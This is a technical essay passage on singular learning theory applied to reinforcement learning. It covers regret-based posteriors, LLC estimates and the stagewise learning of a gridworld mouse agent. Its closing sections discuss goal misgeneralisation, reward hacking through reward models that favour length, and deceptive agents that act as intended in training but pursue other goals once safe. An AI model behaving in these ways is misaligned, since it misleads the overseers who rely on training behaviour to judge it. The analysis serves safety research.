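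Dalcy Ku summarises the theorems behind this in notes posted with *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*. The choices of an agent that is optimal under all the disturbances determine the causal relations among the variables that influence utility. The choices of a nearly optimal agent determine these relations approximately, with an accuracy that depends on the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best available return. The proof is an algorithm that infers the relations by offering the agent choices. For example, suppose the agent must choose between a sure payment s and a bet that pays 1 if some event happens. An optimal agent switches from the bet to the payment when s passes the probability of the event, so varying s reveals that probability.

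These theorems cover only decisions that do not affect the environment variables, as in classification. They exclude the mouse, because each of its moves changes the position it faces next. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses agents that act under uncertainty more generally. It notes that an agent can act optimally by using a world model, but that this does not prove the agent needs one. It then proves quantitative theorems showing that an agent with low average regret must have a world model and a memory that resembles beliefs.

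The need for memory is easier to see. Suppose the mouse glimpses the cheese on its left or on its right, and the cheese then disappears from view. If the mouse later turns the correct way in both cases, its internal state must have differed between them. This shows that the agent retains the information, but not whether it stores it as a map, a single number or an entry in a table.

Researchers have also tried to infer goals from behaviour. Ku describes a measure that uses the most random policy achieving each level of a candidate utility function. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent counts as directed towards the goal if one of these policies predicts its actions well. This method can identify a goal, which a learning coefficient cannot. But Ku objects that it could attribute a goal to a rock that happens to fit the opening of a bottle,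 because it doesn't test whether the rock would adapt if the opening changed. It also cannot separate goals that coincide in the data. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get the same score.

### Why Ku turned to singular learning theory

Ku argues that most selection theorems establish little about an agent's structure because they assume so little structure. They treat the agent as a single node that receives information and emits a decision. Coherence theorems show that an agent satisfying certain axioms behaves as if it maximised a utility function, but not that it computes one. Likewise, the causal theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices. The agent contains a world model in that sense, but the theorem does not show that the agent uses it to produce its choices.

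The "gooder regulator theorem" goes further. It splits the agent into two nodes, the first of which must summarise what it has observed before the second learns which task it faces. If the agent performs optimally, the summary must be equivalent to the function that gives the probability of each possible state of the world, given those observations. The theorem can reach this conclusion about the agent's internal structure because it assumes that the structure contains a bottleneck.

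Singular learning theory (SLT) starts with even more structure, because it studies functions with parameters. Ku reads it as a selection theorem in a broad sense, according to which systems selected for low loss are likely to be in degenerate parts of parameter space. Degeneracy here is a property of the parameters, so two networks with the same behaviour can differ in it. Ku adds that degeneracy implies further properties such as modularity, and concedes that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent lacks a theoretical justification. The claim about modularity is doubtful, because separating modules need not lower λ when the links between them can vary.

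A commenter on Ku's notes proposes using program length instead. Suppose A is a program with the structure of an agent, and a policy is a slightly longer program that behaves like A. Almost no programs of that length behave like A, so the policy is probably A with small changes. The commenter estimates that a proper version of this argument would take 200 pages. Another difficulty is that some other short program may behave like A. For example, the coordinate rule for the mouse is probably shorter than any search.

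### A posterior over policies

SLT as Watanabe developed it concerns prediction. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their parameters w determine a policy, the policy determines how likely each trajectory τ (a full sequence of states, observations and actions) is, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. If R(w) is the expected return and R_max the best available, the regret is

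G(w) = R_max − R(w).

Rewards do not supply a likelihood. Elliott and colleagues therefore use a principle from control theory that relates probability to cost, by which a policy's weight is proportional to e^(−cost), and take regret as the cost. The resulting posterior is

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−nβGₙ(w)),

where Gₙ estimates the regret from n recorded trajectories:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ).

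Here g(τ) is the amount by which the return of τ falls short of the best expected return from the same starting state. The ratio divides the probability of the trajectory under the policy w by its probability under the policy wᵢ that produced it. It is needed because agents learn partly from the experience of their earlier versions. If an earlier version had a probability of 0.1 of producing some trajectory and w has a probability of 0.2, the trajectory counts double. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the action probabilities.

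The main theorem gives a region around a solution w₀ the free energy

Fₙ = n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, both in the first term and in the definition of λ. With little experience, the posterior can concentrate on a simple policy with high regret, and as experience grows it shifts to a complex policy with low regret.

Unlike loss, which comes from probabilities, regret has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policies and λ unchanged, but the posterior then reaches each shift with roughly a tenth of the experience. The theory can therefore predict the order of the stages, but it can predict their timing only after someone has chosen a scale for the rewards.

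### When the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that no trajectory the agent can reach earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the parameters gives an optimal policy. It fails when the agent can bet on a fair coin, receiving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, because the best expected return is 0.5 but half of the trajectories earn 1. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond deterministic environments will require new techniques.

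For solutions that are only locally optimal, the assumption is not enough, and one must also verify a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. The intermediate policies in a training run are only locally optimal, so the theorem does not automatically cover the stages that the experiment was designed to find.

The output layer is another reason to doubt that the theory applies exactly. The experiment's network converts four scores into action probabilities with a softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. An optimal mouse never steps away from the cheese, so the network can approach an optimal policy by making its scores more extreme but cannot reach one with finite weights. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that the exact formula requires the singularity to be exact in the limit of infinite data. For this network,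 the theory can at best be approximately right over a limited range of n.

### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on the mouse described above. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. With a discount factor of 0.98, reaching the cheese on step T is worth 0.98^(T−1). In a fraction α of episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them.

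For intermediate values of α, training paused at a sequence of recognisable policies. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was, which wasted moves once it reached a wall. Then it went efficiently to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay in that direction. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the LLC estimate rose, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

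The LLC estimates below are averages over 25 agents with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, settings that Elliott and colleagues chose because they gave the largest share of runs with both transitions. The returns and regrets follow from the rules of the game for exact versions of the three policies, ignoring the time limit:

| Policy | Return | Regret | LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
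| Up or left at random | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.49 | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
| Straight to the cheese | 0.86 | 0 | 329 (85) |

The order of the policies agrees with the theory. But many measures of complexity would rise as an agent learns to take the cheese's position into account, so putting the numbers into the free energy formula is more informative.

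The middle policy can hold most of the posterior at some n only if the first transition adds less λ per unit of regret saved than the second. The first transition adds 98 to λ and reduces regret by 0.139, a ratio of about 700. The second adds 203 and reduces regret by 0.374, a ratio of about 540. Based on the two leading terms alone, the posterior should therefore skip the middle policy and move directly from the first to the last after about 5,000 episodes. A different reward scale would change the number of episodes, but the posterior would still skip the middle policy.

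The margin is small, however. If the middle policy's LLC were below about 110 instead of 126, the posterior would pass through it, and the estimates are not accurate enough to rule out a value that low. With the values of λ fixed, the same calculation correctly predicts that a larger α or a higher discount factor makes it harder for the middle policy to dominate. In the experiment, agents always skipped it at a discount factor of 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, and sometimes skipped it at 0.98 with α = 0.7.

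The timing fits less well. With a discount factor of 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the regret saved by the first transition from about 0.12 to 0.15, so this transition should come sooner unless the difference in λ also grows. But the formula Elliott and colleagues fitted to the observed times puts the transition at about 850 training steps for α = 0.4 and 1,060 for α = 0.7. As in supervised training, the posterior seems to be a better guide to which solutions appear than to when gradient descent finds them.

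### How local are the estimates?

The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in regret over the samples, and nβ was 1,000 here. An estimate of 329 therefore means the samples around the final policy had an average excess regret of 0.33, almost as much as the regret of the policy that heads for the corner. Many of the sampled agents must have lost much of their ability to find the cheese, so the estimate reflects a wide region and may be a poor measure of the exponent λ at the trained weights.

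The later policies are more fragile under random changes to the weights, even relative to their return. The samples lost about 8 per cent of the return around the first policy, 26 per cent around the second and 38 per cent around the third. Regret cannot exceed a policy's return, so a low return could by itself produce a lower estimate in the early stages. If this were the whole explanation, one would expect the policies to lose roughly equal shares of their return.

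Elliott and colleagues know of the ceiling problem and tried to choose settings that keep the samples' regret away from that of a generic policy. With their localisation strength of 200, at nβ = 1,000, a direction contributes at least half its full amount to the estimate only if its curvature is at least 0.2. The staircase may therefore partly reflect rising curvature, which does not change λ.

### Can the LLC distinguish agents with the same policy?

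In every run, the LLC estimate declined gradually during the final stage, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gradient descent was moving towards simpler representations of the same policy. If so, the decline reflected a change in the agent's internal structure that was not visible in its behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the agent became more confident. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions and scores the right one higher by z, so that a softmax gives the wrong one a probability of 1/(1 + e^z). With z = 3 this probability is 4.7 per cent, and a disturbance that lowers z by 1 raises it to 11.9 per cent. With z = 6 the same disturbance raises it only from 0.25 to 0.67 per cent. The agent makes nearly the same choices in both cases, but with z = 6 it is much less sensitive to changes in its weights. Training that only widened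 the gaps between scores would therefore lower the LLC estimate without reorganising the network. One could test this by scaling the output weights of different checkpoints until the agents are equally confident, and then estimating the LLC again.

The experiment also did not compare two mice with the same policy but different mechanisms, one searching and the other using the coordinate rule. Even if the LLCs of two such mice differed, the difference alone would not be enough to tell which one was searching. One would first have to establish how searching affects the geometry, as Murfet and Troiani did for control flow in Turing machines. Elliott and colleagues propose measuring refined LLCs for single layers, and susceptibilities to changes in the reward or the starting positions. Susceptibilities come closer to identifying a goal, because they could be used to find which parts of the network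 respond when the reward moves from the cheese to the corner.

### Goals and deception

LessWrong users kave and Garrett discussed a more ambitious hope for SLT in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. Garrett wanted a theory of reinforcement learning from which one could derive what trained agents optimise for in different environments and what inside them determines it. The regret theorem is a first step, since it shows how the posterior weights policies relative to one another. But someone still has to supply the policies and describe their goals, as the researchers did in the gridworld when they identified "to the corner" and "to the cheese" by looking at the agent's moves.

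The theorem has a consequence for safety if the candidate policies are known. After n episodes, a simpler policy with the wrong goal has more posterior mass than the intended one as long as the difference in λ exceeds n/log n times the difference in regret. Suppose the intended policy's λ is higher by 200, and the wrong policy loses a reward of 1 in one episode out of 100. The intended policy then has more posterior mass after about 250,000 episodes. If the wrong policy fails only once in 10,000 episodes, it keeps the larger posterior mass until about 35 million episodes.

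Elliott and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent performs well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A mouse whose training stopped at step 2,000 would head for the corner. They suggest that reward hacking could arise similarly if a reward model learns to favour longer answers because this is simpler than judging quality. They also suggest that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere, because this is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each. The gridworld tests neither of these conjectures. The mouse is also a weak example of an agent, since it sees the whole grid and needs neither memory nor planning.

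The clearest case of misgeneralisation is α = 0, where the cheese is in the corner in every training episode. Heading for the corner and heading for the cheese then both have zero regret, so only λ and the smaller terms could favour one over the other. In earlier work with this environment, agents learned to head for the corner. The estimates of 126 and 329 do not explain this result, because they include the harm from errors in episodes where the cheese is elsewhere, and training has no such episodes at α = 0. Only the difference in λ for the corner episodes matters in this case, and it could be much smaller.

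Deception is a harder case of the same difficulty. A deceptive agent behaves as intended during training and pursues another goal when it can do so safely. It has the same regret in training as an honest agent, so the regret term does not favour the honest agent. The bias towards programs that correct errors does not favour it either, because error correction can protect a deceptive agent's goal just as well as an honest agent's.

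A deceptive agent could have a higher or lower λ than an honest one. The steps that a deceptive agent takes only after training add nothing to λ, since damaging them doesn't affect its performance in training. But the agent must also work out during training whether it is safe to act on its own goal, and mistakes in that step would hurt its performance, which raises λ. An honest agent doesn't need this step, but it may need a more detailed representation of what people want. Which effect is larger depends on how a particular network implements the two policies, and no one has measured it.
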